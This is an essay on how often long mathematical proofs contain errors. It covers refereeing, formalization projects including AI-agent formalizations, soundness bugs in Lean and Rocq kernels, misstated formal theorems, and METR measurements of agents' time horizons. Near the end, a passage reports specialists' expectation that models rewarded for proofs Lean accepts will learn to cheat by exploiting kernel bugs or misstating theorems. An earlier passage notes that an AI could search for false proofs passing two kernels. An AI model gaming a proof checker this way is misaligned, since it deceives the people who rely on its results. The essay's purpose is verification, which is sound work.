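The most prestigious journals often judge a paper's importance before checking its correctness. Greiffenhagen (2023) describes "quick opinions", in which an editor asks a senior expert whether a paper is important enough and sends it for a full review only if the answer is favourable. Referees therefore check only papers that an expert already likes, which saves a great deal of work but may also make them less suspicious.

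In the full review, most referees look only for the places where they expect trouble. *Accepted proofs* (2023) adds that many of them write that they don't need to see the revised paper, because they are sure the author can deal with the remaining issues. In that case only the author checks the repairs.

Gaps in a written proof make checking harder still. Frans and Kosolosky describe the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between steps an author worked out but omitted to save space and steps the author never worked out. Fallis calls the second kind untraversed gaps, and thinks mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with steps that nobody has worked out. Both kinds of omission look the same on the page, so a referee can tell them apart only by supplying the step or asking the author.

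References to earlier theorems, which Davis called "splicing", are a similar problem. The reader has to confirm that all the conditions of the cited theorem hold in the new setting. If the cited paper left out a condition, as seven of the 50 *Annals* papers did, even a careful reader may reach a wrong conclusion.

Proofs that include computer calculations need a different kind of check, which a referee may not do. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined a proof published in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* in 2025 that relies on a certificate, a set of exact calculations meant to confirm one part of the argument. Zheng used an AI system to compare the formulas with the code and to help write test scripts. He checked every error he reports against a specific place in the paper or its code, and checked the numerical errors against exact calculations that others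 can repeat. He concluded that the certificate doesn't prove what the paper claims, although the theorem may well be true. The journal version corrected none of these faults, which were already in the preprint.

Readers mostly don't do the checking that referees leave undone. Keith Weber interviewed mathematics professors at an American university, and Frans and Kosolosky quote two of them. One said he doesn't read the proofs in journal papers if he is convinced that the result is true. The other assumes that a proof is correct if it is in a journal. Others said they do pay attention to correctness. In Greiffenhagen's account, mathematicians treat publication as only a first step, and fully accept a result once others have used it and it has held up over time. But an error can survive if referees and later readers rely on each other to find it.

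Vladimir Voevodsky described finding an error in one of his own papers from the early 1990s. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the paper at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own work without noticing the error. He proved a weaker lemma, which was enough for all the applications.

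In a 2014 remark that Bernstein quotes, Voevodsky attributed this to trust in known authors and in familiar-looking arguments that are hard to check. Referees who focus on unfamiliar steps will tend to skip these arguments, and adding more referees with the same habit would not help much. Voevodsky turned to proof assistants because he no longer wanted to depend on human readers.

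## What computer-checked proofs found in the human originals

People have formalized several of the long proofs described above in proof assistants, and doing so also checks the originals for errors. Someone formalizing a proof has to supply any step the author skipped with a word like "clearly", and will get stuck if that step is false.

Authors leave many steps out of their written proofs. Feit and Thompson proved the odd order theorem, which is that every finite simple group except the cyclic ones has an even number of elements. To check the proof in Rocq, Georges Gonthier's team needed about 170 lines of code for each page of the two books they followed, according to the counts in *FormaTheoria*.

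A formalizer who gets stuck hasn't necessarily found an error in the original. The formalizer may have mistranslated the statement or may still need some earlier theorem, and all three problems look the same at first. In the Tsinghua project, AI agents revised 284 of 10,417 formal definitions and theorems because pieces would not fit together. The team lists only four errors in the source books and articles, so most of the revisions were due to translation problems and differences in the authors' conventions.

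### Projects led by people

Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem, finished in 2005, is about 60,000 lines long. He followed the 1997 proof and wrote the programs that check its configurations inside Rocq, so that he could also prove the programs correct. Much of the remaining work was proving facts that textbooks treat as obvious, such as that a closed curve drawn on a map has an inside and an outside. Gonthier replaced the drawings with a combinatorial structure and proved a version of this fact there. He had to fill in steps that earlier writers had skipped, but he reported no error that put the theorem in doubt.

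He then led the team that formalized the odd order theorem. They took six years and wrote about 150,000 lines, of which some 40,000 were for the theorem itself and the rest for reusable libraries.

Thomas Hales started the Flyspeck project to convince the world that his proof of the Kepler conjecture was correct (Computational Complexity weblog, 2026). The project took eleven years and about 20 person-years of work, and produced roughly 500,000 lines of computer-checked proof. In 2010, four years before it ended, Hales and his colleagues published a revision of the original proof with a list of its errors, all of which they could repair.

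Part of Flyspeck tested a computer calculation in Hales's proof, which needs a complete list of the graphs that could describe a counterexample. His 1998 list had 5,128. Tobias Nipkow and two colleagues wrote a program for the same search, proved it correct in Isabelle, and found only 2,771 graphs, all of them on Hales's list. The extra graphs were harmless, like most of Lam's miscounts in the search for a projective plane.

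Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 on a theorem at the base of a new approach to analysis. He wanted to convince himself that the proof was correct, and he suspected that nobody else had dared to look at the details. In 2020 he asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, whether Lean could check it (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Johan Commelin led the work, which Scholze named the Liquid Tensor Experiment. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists finished it in 18 months, with 90,000 lines of code.

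Scholze reported that his written proof was correct apart from the usual small imprecisions, though one of them worried him for a day. The proof measures an object by the smallest size among its representatives, but a smallest one may not exist. (For example, there is no smallest number greater than 1, because some are as close to 1 as you like.) Small changes to the argument fixed the problem, which Scholze thought a human reader would probably have missed. The team also found that a simpler construction could replace a deep theorem he had relied on. In a remark quoted in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, he called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

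### Fifteen sources for part of the classification

The Tsinghua project, released in August 2026, formalized part of the classification of finite simple groups, from the odd order theorem to the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which identifies the simple groups that contain a certain kind of subgroup. AI agents wrote more than 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months, and people helped when the agents got stuck.

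The team gave the agents three books. While formalizing them, the agents followed references to twelve more books and articles, which supplied 680 of the 1,037 pages they consulted. Separate agents translated statements into Lean, proved them, reviewed the translations and resolved conflicts between sources. The longest run by a single agent lasted nine days, and the software condensed the agent's working notes 606 times because they kept outgrowing what the model can read at once.

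Half of the project's formal statements are at the end of dependency chains of length two or less. But the longest chain has 458 levels, and levels 342 to 360 have exactly one statement each. The team interprets this as a nearly serial stretch, where a single false statement could have blocked everything above it.

The errors that the team found in the printed sources were all much more local than that.

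The proof of the odd order theorem assumes a counterexample and sorts some of its subgroups, each called M, into five types. Part of the definition of type I concerns a normal subgroup H of M. For some prime p, the largest normal subgroup of H whose size is not divisible by p must be cyclic. Helmut Bender and George Glauberman's book has M where it should have H. The agents repeatedly failed to prove a proposition from the book's definition and passed the problem to people, who saw from the printed proof that it needed H. Thomas Peterfalvi's book, the other main source, has the same error, probably because one definition was copied from the other. Comparing the two books would not have exposed it, as with the six errors in Babbage's logarithm tables.

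Gonthier's team worked from the same two books and finished in 2012. The Tsinghua team thinks Gonthier's team may have run into the same problem. If so, the correction has been in the Rocq code for 14 years, where few readers of the books would look for it.

In an appendix, Peterfalvi states a lemma whose proof needs a certain subgroup to have an odd number of elements, but the lemma omits this condition. He uses the lemma only where he already knows the number is odd, so the omission did no damage. The agents added the condition without help. Seven of the 50 theorems from the *Annals* that Browning and colleagues translated had the same kind of fault.

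Bertram Huppert's textbook misprints Dickson's theorem, which lists all the subgroups of PSL₂(pᶠ), where p is a prime. One entry covers subgroups built from a group of order pᵐ and a cyclic group of order t. Here t must divide both pᵐ − 1 and (pᶠ − 1)/d, where d is 2 if p is odd and 1 if p is 2. Huppert divides pᵐ − 1 by d instead, so his conditions are that t divides (pᵐ − 1)/d and pᶠ − 1.

PSL₂(9) provides a small counterexample to Huppert's conditions. It has the same structure as the group of even rearrangements of six objects. One of its subgroups consists of the six rearrangements that permute objects 1, 2 and 3 in any way and swap 4 and 5 only when needed to make the whole rearrangement even. This subgroup has pᵐ = 3 and t = 2. The correct conditions allow it, because 2 divides both 3 − 1 = 2 and (9 − 1)/2 = 4. Huppert's conditions exclude it, because 2 does not divide (3 − 1)/2 =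 1. The agents found counterexamples to the printed statement, and people then worked out the correct one.

The fourth error is an extra basis element in a proof by Graham Higman, who wrote u₀, …, uₘ when the basis should end at uₘ₋₁. The agents corrected this too.

The team also found two places where sources differ but neither is wrong. For example, Bender and Glauberman require every subgroup of a certain kind to have a property, while Peterfalvi requires only one of them to have it. The two definitions are equivalent because, by a standard theorem, all these subgroups are essentially copies of each other. A human reader would probably never notice the difference, but the agents had to prove the equivalence before they could use results from one book in the other.

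### Defects per hundred pages

Four defects in 1,037 pages is 0.39 per hundred pages, or about one every 260 pages. Counting the wrong letter once for each book raises the rate to 0.48. With so few cases, the data are compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 1 per hundred pages.

The true rate is probably higher than 0.39. The team reports every problem that the agents passed to people, including two of the four defects. It found the other two by reading the agents' logs afterwards, and warns that this search may have missed others.

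Axiom's rate for the original classification is lower, at 0.23 noteworthy errors per hundred pages, but it excludes misprints, which make up much of the Tsinghua count. Probably none of the four would count under Lamport's definition. At the rate suggested by Bergman's reviews, one serious error in 50 pages, these sources should have contained about 21 serious errors.

One likely reason for the difference is that 983 of the pages come from books. Several of the books have been standard references for decades, and book authors can drop arguments that gave trouble in the original papers. The other 54 pages come from four articles, including Higman's.

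Another reason is that the agents did not have to follow the printed proofs. When an agent proves a statement by its own argument, the result doesn't show whether the printed argument was right. For one step of the odd order theorem, the agents used a theorem of Glauberman's, while Gonthier's team had followed Bender and Glauberman's appendices and used a theorem of Lluis Puig's. The agents' proof is therefore no evidence that those appendices are correct. But two teams have now proved the odd order theorem in different proof assistants and by partly different routes, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

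*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that even if Lean accepts an AI system's formal version of a proof, the written proof that came with it can still be wrong.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

On 7 August 2026 a small team at the AI company Anthropic set its model Claude to work formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. By the evening of 17 August, dozens of Claude agents working in parallel had finished a proof in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives its size as 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines. This is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library, but duplication inflates the total, since about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of material elsewhere in the project. The duplication arose because the agents worked on the theorems separately.

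Anthropic reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University that stores every theorem statement in a shared graph. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming simpler statements, which other agents then prove separately. People suggested priorities, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

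In this arrangement, agents may build on a false statement for days before it becomes clear that nobody can prove it. To avoid wasting that work, other agents usually checked that a new statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic published excerpts from the agents' work, mostly chosen by Claude, and has not independently verified the mathematics in them.

On the third day, one agent planned a proof that relied on a claim about a family of functions. Each function can be written as a series in a variable q, and the agent claimed that the denominators in any one series stay below some limit. Another agent pointed out that this was wrong. A counterexample is 1/(pj + 1), where j is a standard function whose series begins with 1/q. If we keep only that first term, we get

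q/(p + q) = q/p − q²/p² + q³/p³ − …

and the denominators grow without limit. The first agent dropped its plan, noting that the statement it had wanted to prove might still be true.

On the ninth day, an agent noticed at 10:10 a.m. that a statement was false as written. The agents corrected it and had proved the whole branch that depended on it by 12:54 p.m.

Two more cases come from the last day. That morning, an agent acting as reviewer approved a false lemma. Before anyone tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only reasoned about.

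About an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to another lemma that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer had cancelled a multiplication by r from both sides of an equation between maps, which isn't always valid. On a clock face, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2. The cancellation would have been valid for maps that respect addition, but the lemma also covered maps that don't. The reviewer rechecked its reasoning, found the mistake and decided to post a correction.

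Two and a half hours earlier, an agent had made almost the same mistake in its own work, cancelling a multiplication on the wrong side, and had corrected it at once. This is a small example of a habit shared by copies of one model, but the copies caught each other's mistakes in all four exchanges above, so their errors were not completely correlated. Anthropic says the reviews caught several false statements early, but does not say how many they missed.

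These reviews saved time, but the correctness of the final theorem doesn't depend on them, because Lean's kernel checked the proof. If a false statement had slipped through, no agent could have proved it, and every theorem that relied on it would have stayed unfinished.

Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it depended on were true. After the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems, then built the whole proof as one project to confirm that it rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

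Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the result. He had been leading a human effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, with funding until 2029. His project currently assumes some deep results from the 1980s, but he said the new proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics. He concluded that such AI-made formal proofs are "robust enough to be built upon". He expects the same methods to find errors in the existing literature and reduce referees' work.

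Neither of Anthropic's two accounts mentions an error in the published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This supports the theorem but is weak evidence that the papers of Wiles and Taylor are free of errors. The agents mainly followed a later exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. They proved the deep theorems along the way only in the special cases that the argument needs, so an error in the other cases would not have stopped them. Anthropic also removed the agents' notes from the published files, so if an agent noticed a wrong formula in a paper and worked around it, the files may no longer mention it.

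### Errors that turned up on the way

Buzzard's own project had already found an error in 2024, in Norbert Roby's old proof. Buzzard's modern route to the theorem needs divided powers, a substitute for xⁿ/n! in number systems where division by n! is impossible. Antoine Chambert-Loir noticed Roby's mistake while formalizing this theory.

The newer proof that replaced Roby's appears to be in an appendix to a 1978 book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. Bernstein notes that Buzzard alluded to errors in that appendix too. They must have been repairable, since the theory is still accepted, but for a short time it depended on a wrong proof and a replacement that nobody had recently checked.

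Formalization now also catches errors in text written by language models. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post from August 2026, Buzzard describes uploading some classic papers to two AI systems and having them write a single exposition for his project. He gave the exposition to a group with a formalization tool, and a day later they showed him a counterexample to one of its claims.

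When Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to formalize a widely cited 2006 physics paper, he found an error that was more serious for the paper itself. The paper is about a model with two Higgs fields instead of one, and its authors claimed that a certain condition guarantees that the model is stable. He found a case that satisfies the condition but is not stable, so the theorem is false. According to Newsbomb, he doesn't expect this to cause trouble for the later papers that cite it.

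### Many small errors and few fatal ones

Formalization has found dozens of errors in the literature of long proofs, but almost all were local, and none of the large theorems turned out to be false. People fixed the local errors by changing a letter, adding a condition that everyone had assumed, or replacing one lemma with a weaker one. The main exception among the projects described here is Walter's 1986 proof, which contained a false claim that took a new argument to get around.

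This record is not representative of long proofs in general, because people spend years formalizing a theorem only if they are already nearly certain it is true. They also mostly work from a rewritten version of the proof, as the table shows.

| Theorem | Original proof | Text the formalizers followed | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours | 1976 | new proof, 1997 | about 5 years | 60,000 |
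| Odd order | 1963 | two later books | 6 years | 150,000 |
| Kepler | 1998 | Hales's rewritten proof | 11 years | 500,000 |
| Fermat | 1995 | exposition, 1995 | 11 days | 13 million |

Mathematicians had rewritten Appel and Haken's argument and Feit and Thompson's 255-page proof, removing many errors, before any computer checked the new versions. Nobody has formalized the originals line by line, so we don't know how many mistakes they contain.

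Scholze's theorem was different because it was new and hardly anyone had read the proof. The proof held up, but Scholze is an exceptionally careful mathematician, and he had worked on it for a year before he asked for help. Axiom's project came closest to auditing original papers, and it found the most errors.

Unscreened proofs contain errors much more often. Anthropic notes that people produced 621 incorrect proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem in the first year after a prize for it was announced in 1908. A proof assistant would have rejected all of them. Formalizing Wiles's first version from 1993 would also have exposed a nearly fatal error, but the referees found it first.

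Publicity can also bias the record in the opposite direction. The 2006 paper on Higgs fields was the first physics paper that Tooby-Smith tried to check in this way, according to *Наукові дослідження з фізики містять помилки*, from the Ukrainian news site Focus (2026). Its authors agreed that it was wrong, and he was told that a correction would follow. If only one such paper in twenty contained a serious error, he would have been unlikely to find one on his first attempt. But newspapers would hardly have reported that a physics paper was correct, so this case is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

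A fairer test would be to formalize ordinary papers chosen at random and record everything that had to change. AI systems have made this much less work. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turns whole research papers into Lean projects. Experts judged that 473 of its 494 formal statements and definitions matched the papers. Someone would have to examine each of the other 21 by hand, because a mismatch can hide an error in the paper or introduce a new one.

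A larger sample may come from the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing and correcting since 2005. Axiom announced in November 2026 that its agents had translated about 7,654 pages of it into some 16 million lines of Lean, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Those pages should contain about 30 defects at the rate in the Tsinghua sources, or about 150 serious errors at the rate suggested by Bergman's reviews. A full list of the corrections the agents had to make would show which figure is closer for a text that thousands of people use.

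## Errors that proof checkers let through

People wrote the software that accepted the formal proofs of the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem, and it can let errors through in two ways. The kernel may have a bug that makes it accept an invalid proof, or it may correctly accept a proof of a statement that doesn't mean what its readers think it means.

### Proofs of a falsehood

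A proof checker's kernel has a soundness bug if it can accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof is enough for someone to prove any statement with it, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration in Lean, calls such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent".

The developers of Rocq, called Coq until recently, keep a public list of the critical bugs found since version 8.0, which came out in 2004. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) quotes an earlier estimate of one critical bug found per year on average. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) likewise reports that someone gets Coq to accept a proof of a falsehood at least once a year, and attributes this to programming mistakes rather than the design of the kernel. At one a year, there would have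 been roughly twenty since 2004.

Two parts of the kernel have caused several of these bugs. One is the guard check, which confirms that every recursive definition eventually stops, because a definition that only refers back to itself works like a proof that assumes its own conclusion. The other is the universe check, which sorts types into levels so that no type can contain itself and create a paradox. Coq 8.7.2 fixed a universe bug that had been in every release since 8.5, about two years earlier. The release notes for Rocq 9.1 list a correction to the guard check. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records another universe flaw, which Red Hat's Fedora project logged on 24 August 2026 and closed on 6 October after updating its Rocq packages. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and these two checks look like an example.

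Checkers that fewer people have examined can be much worse. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) describes rewriting the checker of Mizar, an old proof assistant whose source code was not public. Going through it line by line exposed four ways to prove a falsehood. Outside mathematics, *Keel* (2026) presents a formally verified checker for proofs that small programs are safe to run inside an operating system. While building it, the team found 13 bugs in an existing checker, which did not check some kinds of proof step at all. These kinds made up 7.2% of the steps in the 361 files that the existing checker's developers had used to evaluate it. The team found one of the 13 bugs when they could not prove a lemma about the old checker's rules, much as people find false steps in mathematics papers by formalizing them.

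Bugs in a checker do less lasting damage than errors in a paper, because a computer can repeat the check. When group theorists corrected the Schur multiplier of M22, nobody checked every paper that had used the old value. After the Mizar developers fixed the four bugs in their checker, they also patched the library of proofs that the old version had accepted. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* doesn't report that any theorem in the library was false.

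### Eight bugs in a month

For years Lean had a cleaner record than Rocq. According to *Lean4Lean*, which describes a Lean kernel written in Lean, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, the developers of Lean 4 released fixes for eight soundness bugs.

Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean release notes, 2026). The second let Lean's kernel accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar had made with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. From 6, for example, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

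According to the developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a falsehood on 28 July and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. The conjecture is still open, as it was before Kumar's proof. Kumar apparently knew that his proof was wrong. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) says he used it as a playful advertisement for his company, which works with a formally verified checker he helped to write, and that people who reviewed the proof could see that it was a cheat.

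The Lean release of 10 August fixed three more soundness bugs and one possible one. The release of 21 August fixed the last three, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. In all, AI systems helped to find at least five of the eight. The bugs probably came to light that summer because people began to search much harder, not because Lean's programmers became careless, so the earlier clean record partly reflects how little anyone had searched.

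Lean's developers don't think these bugs put ordinary mathematics at risk. According to Lean's notes of 14 September, the last three affect only deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check strangers' proofs, not to people who write their own. The same is true of the Collatz bug, because Lean's normal front end rejects the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. This reasoning covers only known bugs, but a mathematician's honest mistake is very unlikely to match one of them exactly.

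Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, declines to gloat about Lean in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic. He writes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that for all he knows someone will find a monstrous new one tomorrow.

### Why a second kernel agreed

Kumar's false disproof also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda didn't have the official kernel's bug, but it had a different one that let the proof through. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's kernel had a fix about a week before the Lean report, but the proof was checked with a week-old version without the fix. According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

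A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its programmers had carried over that part of the code. Maskelyne's two computers produced the same kind of common-cause error when they copied from each other. The table shows how the two outside kernels fared with four of the bugs that affected the official one.

| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
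| Collatz disproof, July | old version accepted the false proof | had the same bug |
| Stored comparisons, August | rejected the false proofs | no report |
| Test for propositions, August | accepted the false proof | probably not affected |
| Memory corruption, August | not affected | probably affected |

The last entry is an inference. According to Lean's notes of 21 August, the memory bug did not affect kernels that run without Lean's own runtime, but lean4lean uses that runtime.

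So nanoda let through two of the four, but that rate is probably too pessimistic for honest work. The earlier calculations about two clerks assumed random mistakes, and a random mistake in a long proof would very rarely fit a bug in each of two kernels. A person or AI system trying to get a false proof accepted, however, can look for one that passes both. The developers conclude that a second kernel still helps, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date.

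More kernels make such a search harder if they are independent. In a June 2026 talk, Lean's developers listed the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and another Rust kernel, and invited anyone to submit more to a public test site. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* shows that one entry rejected all 49 invalid test proofs and accepted 100 of 102 valid ones. But its programmer started from a copy of nanoda, so it may have inherited bugs that the tests don't cover. When kernels share code, counting how many accept a proof overstates the evidence, just as counting logarithm tables derived from Vlacq's does.

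A kernel can also be small enough to verify completely. Thomas Hales writes in *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) that the kernel of HOL Light, which he used for the Kepler conjecture, is about 400 lines long. Programmers have proved it correct in HOL Light itself. They had to add an extra axiom because Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A faulty kernel might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness, so they also translated the proof automatically into two related proof assistants, which accepted it.

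The MetaCoq team wrote a specification of Rocq's rules and a checker that provably follows them. Someone still has to read the specification and confirm that it describes the intended logic. According to *Lean4Lean*, one advantage of writing a kernel in Lean is that people can verify it in Lean too, but that work is unfinished. In September 2026, the missing parts included nested inductive types, the complicated definitions behind the Collatz bug.

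### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A perfect kernel would still accept a misstated theorem. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A correct formal version is:

For every whole number N ≥ 0, there is a prime p > N such that p + 2 is also prime.

Suppose someone writes "if p > N, then" where the statement should have "p > N and":

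For every whole number N ≥ 0 there is a whole number p ≥ 0 such that, if p > N, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

A file might try to state that there are infinitely many primes by writing "for every natural number N there is a natural number p such that if p > N, then p is prime." Choosing p = 0 always works, because 0 is never greater than N and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The proof takes a line or two and every kernel will accept it, but it establishes nothing about primes. A mistake in a definition can have the same effect. If the file defined "prime" to mean "odd", the correct version, "p > N and p is prime", would be just as easy to prove, and its wording would look right to anyone who didn't look up the definition.

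Misstatements seem to be far more common than kernel bugs. Experts wrote and reviewed Browning and colleagues' 50 Lean translations of *Annals* theorems, but 11 (22%) had mistakes. With only 50 theorems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%. The system in *Paper2Lean* produced mismatches in 21 of 494 statements and definitions (about 4%). In the Tsinghua project, AI agents had to revise under 3% of their formal definitions and theorems.

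These figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but there is a reason to expect more undetected mistakes in a final theorem than in the steps towards it. If an intermediate statement is false, nobody can prove it. If it is trivial, like the faulty twin prime statement, it is usually too weak to support the next step. Either way, somebody gets stuck and looks for the cause. No later proof in the project uses the final theorem, so a mistake there is easier to miss.

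People can test whether a finished theorem was stated correctly by deriving consequences from it. For example, the correct twin prime statement implies that there is a pair of twin primes above 100. Someone who tried to derive this from the faulty statement would have to find the pair separately, and would soon notice the problem.

### What people still have to read

The kernel checks that the final theorem follows from the axioms, so readers who want only that theorem need to read only its statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms. In Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a wrong definition of a modular form in the middle of the proof would make some intermediate theorems misleading, but the final theorem would still be proved.

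For Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement, definitions and axioms that a person must check are very short compared with the proof. The goal was a single line about positive whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that software compared this line with the version already in Mathlib and found that they match. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work, to read the 13 million lines of the full proof. A careful reader who spent ten hours on the statement, definitions and axioms, as a referee might on an ordinary paper, would need about 1/3,600 of that time.

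*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows why it is also worth checking which axioms a proof uses. The security company used a bug outside the kernel to make Lean 4.33.1 display a very short, worthless proof of the theorem as correct. But Lean's list of the axioms used in that proof included a fourth besides the standard three on which Anthropic's proof rests. The extra axiom meant that the short proof relied on Lean's compiler. Lean's developers merged a fix for the most serious part about three hours after the report and corrected the rest within five days.

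Anyone who wants to build on Anthropic's intermediate results has more to read. For instance, before using its version of Mazur's theorem, a number theorist would have to check the theorem's statement and definitions, including which special case it covers.

Other theorems have much longer statements. The classification of finite simple groups states that every such group is on a certain list, so a reader must check the definitions of eighteen infinite families and 26 sporadic groups. If a definition accidentally left out a real simple group, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. A definition that admitted groups that don't belong would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, so readers should look for that kind of mistake.

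It isn't clear how well readers will spot a flaw in a long proof when its maker has tried to hide it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet on this between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes the recommended checks but is wrong, and experienced Lean programmers who examine it need at least 48 hours to find out. Either a kernel bug or a misstated theorem would count.

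Max expects AI developers to reward their models for proofs that Lean accepts, and he expects some models to learn to cheat. Thomas agrees that models will try to cheat, but thinks Lean gives users so many ways to inspect a proof that one of them would reveal a hidden trick. He admits that he has thought less about misstated theorems.

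## Long reasoning by language models, with and without outside checks

Most long reasoning by language models never goes through a proof checker. To measure its reliability, some researchers give AI agents realistic tasks of different lengths, and others give models artificial problems with a known number of steps.

### Failure rates on long tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks and how often AI agents complete them. An agent's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put GPT-4's time horizon at four minutes. One of the researchers behind the measure explained in a note from METR (2026) that the time horizon isn't how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually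 finish tasks much faster than people.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) asked whether agents have a fixed chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives every agent a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of the one-hour tasks, a quarter of the two-hour tasks and one in sixteen of the four-hour tasks. Ord found that this curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. A fixed failure rate also predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

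The people METR timed did better on long tasks than a fixed failure rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a fixed rate, about 6% would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also said that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern, and that mixing easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the agents' curves.

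For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It completes 55% of one-hour tasks, 38% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single fixed rate that matches the 55% would predict only 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to fall as tasks get longer because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

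In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate after seeing someone fit a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same data. Its shape parameter k is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if the rate falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. The estimates of k were below 1 for all the models, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. He also warned that nobody knows how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time, because the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull estimate of this length is one-twentieth of METR's.

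But the mixture of easy and hard tasks in the example would also give a k below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of these shapes can't show that the failure rate falls during a task, however accurately METR measures them. In Zhao's model, a failure rate that rises during each task can always produce the same curve if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

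Repeated runs of the same task show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed equals the success rate at two hours. In the example above, both are 38%. If the rate falls during a task, the second hour of a long task is safer than the first hour of a new run, so a single task with the same chance of success as the two short runs is longer than two hours. If the rate rises, it is shorter.

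METR runs each task several times, so Zhao could apply this test to its data. None of the models showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, the test pointed to a rising rate. In the newer set, five strong models had enough runs launched at different times, and the test pointed to a rising rate for three of them. When Zhao used only the tasks in the newer set that people had timed, it did so for none of the ten strongest models.

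Zhao also suggests that the apparent rise may occur because long tasks are harder for agents than the human working time indicates. Checking this would require giving agents the same task at several lengths. The test also assumes that runs of one task fail together only because the task is hard, which the data can't confirm. The claim that agents get safer as they go therefore has little support, but the claim that they get worse is not established either.

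All these tasks are short compared with the hand computations. METR warned in 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so these measurements provide no direct evidence about work that takes people months, let alone the twenty years Delaunay spent.

### Chains with a known number of steps

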